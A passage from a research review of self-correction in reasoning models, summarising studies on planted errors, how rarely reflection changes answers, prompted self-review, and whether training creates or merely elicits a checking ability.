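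*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and natural errors in four open reasoning models. In the three models derived from R1, 55 to 78 percent of GSM8K problems with a planted error ended with wrong reasoning followed by a right final answer, because the models had dropped the error without saying so. With no planted error, that happened on at most 1.9 percent of problems. Since most natural reasoning was right, the fairer figure is the share of wrong natural reasoning that led to a right answer. On GSM8K, that share was between 5 and 11 percent across all four models, still far below the rate for planted errors.

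### How often reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what natural checking contributes. They took 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models, had another model mark every place where the text reached an answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 17 and 48 percent of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, but it helped all eight models, unlike the prompted reviews of 2023.

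Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it, and found that first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.3 and 0.1. They then trained ordinary models on reasoning texts that either stopped after the first answer or continued to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longer texts were 4.05 points more accurate, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Increasing the share of texts that contained a real correction from 0% to 100% did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

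This method doesn't detect corrections made before the first complete answer. If a model fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, the method records this only as a good first answer. The study therefore shows that checking a finished answer adds little in these models, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from checking along the way.

### A prompted review on top of built-in checking

If a reasoning model has already fixed the errors it can find, asking it to review its answer again should help little. Recent results are mostly consistent with this, as are the smaller gains that Stav and colleagues found for their strongest model. Tao and colleagues saw no consistent benefit for DeepSeek-R1, whose score rose from 94.8 to 95.3 percent on MalAlgoQA but fell from 53.6 to 52.0 percent on questions about time. Later tests on GPT-5 models showed the same pattern. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*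 reports limited gains and long running times for reasoning models, but its example, DeepSeek-V3, is an ordinary chat model.

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), small models reviewed their own answers to 500 maths and 500 knowledge questions, and the number they got right rose or fell by no more than five. In maths, self-review brought no gain but did almost no damage. The models kept 467 of the 468 right answers they had given to questions another model got wrong. When they reviewed the other model's answers instead, they ended up with the right answer to only 306 of those questions.

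*SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures for leading models. Its 248 cases are decisions from research projects run by AI agents, in which a senior researcher had overruled the agent's plan. Five models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and xAI's Grok 4.6) read the project files and chose between the original plan and the corrected one. They then reconsidered twice without being told whether they had chosen correctly. Each model saw every case with the two plans in both orders, which gives 2,480 choices at each stage.

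Average accuracy rose from 39.2 to 44.0 percent after the first review, then fell to 42.3 percent after the second. The first review corrected 28 percent of the wrong choices (422) and changed 31 percent of the right ones to wrong (302). The second corrected 264 wrong choices and changed 305 right ones to wrong.

Terra accounts for almost all of the first gain, 113 of the net 120 choices. Its accuracy rose from 29.2 to 52.0 percent before falling to 42.7. The other four models together gained a net seven choices out of 1,984. Terra also started well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so even random changes would have raised its accuracy. Sun and colleagues kept only cases on which models' choices had varied, so the accuracies don't describe research decisions in general. But these are hard judgments with many errors left to fix, and two more reviews produced few lasting corrections.

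### Creating an ability or using one

Training may create an ability to check answers, or it may only make a model use an ability it already had. *Self-Correction Bench* supports the second possibility, since adding "Wait" was enough to trigger corrections, and its author calls the ability "latent rather than absent". Phan and colleagues found further support by measuring how a model's internal activity differed between runs that silently recovered from a planted error and ordinary runs. Adding that difference to the model's activity made it better at finding mistakes without any training.

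But all of this evidence depends on planted errors, and models handle their own errors much less well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) concludes from tests on four open models that the main obstacle is failing to notice errors during reasoning. Even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems. Self-correction training may have added part of models' ability to catch and fix their own errors, even if they could already catch other people's.

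*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) directly tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model could gain a new ability, using four logic puzzles that the model had failed in all of 64 attempts. The model critiqued its wrong attempts while looking at a verified solution, and training used those critiques to discourage the faulty passages. The model then solved two of the three puzzles that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. But this was a single run, and the model may already have been able to solve the puzzles before training, since a model that solves a puzzle once in 100 attempts would still fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

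A stricter test would take the wrong answers that a trained model corrects and have the untrained model revise them thousands of times. If the untrained model occasionally makes the same corrections, training has made them more common. If it never does, training has probably added a new ability. To separate checking from solving, both models should also judge the same fixed set of right and wrong solutions. Jiao and colleagues ran part of this test by having several models revise the same first answers. The jointly trained model did best, but it was also the best solver, so it might have scored as well by ignoring the first answer and starting again.

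On either reading, the outside help comes earlier, during training. Each right-or-wrong score gives up to one bit of information from the answer key, and training stores some of it in the weights. The argument from the data-processing inequality treats the weights as fixed, so it doesn't rule out what training achieves. When the model later revises an answer alone, the correction is intrinsic by Huang and colleagues' definition, but it depends on many earlier checks against known answers. Where no answer key exists, a model can benefit only if the skill carries over from subjects that have one. Kumar and colleagues, with SCoRe, and Jiao and colleagues, with joint training, haven't yet shown that it does, because they tested their models on the same kinds of problem they had trained them on.
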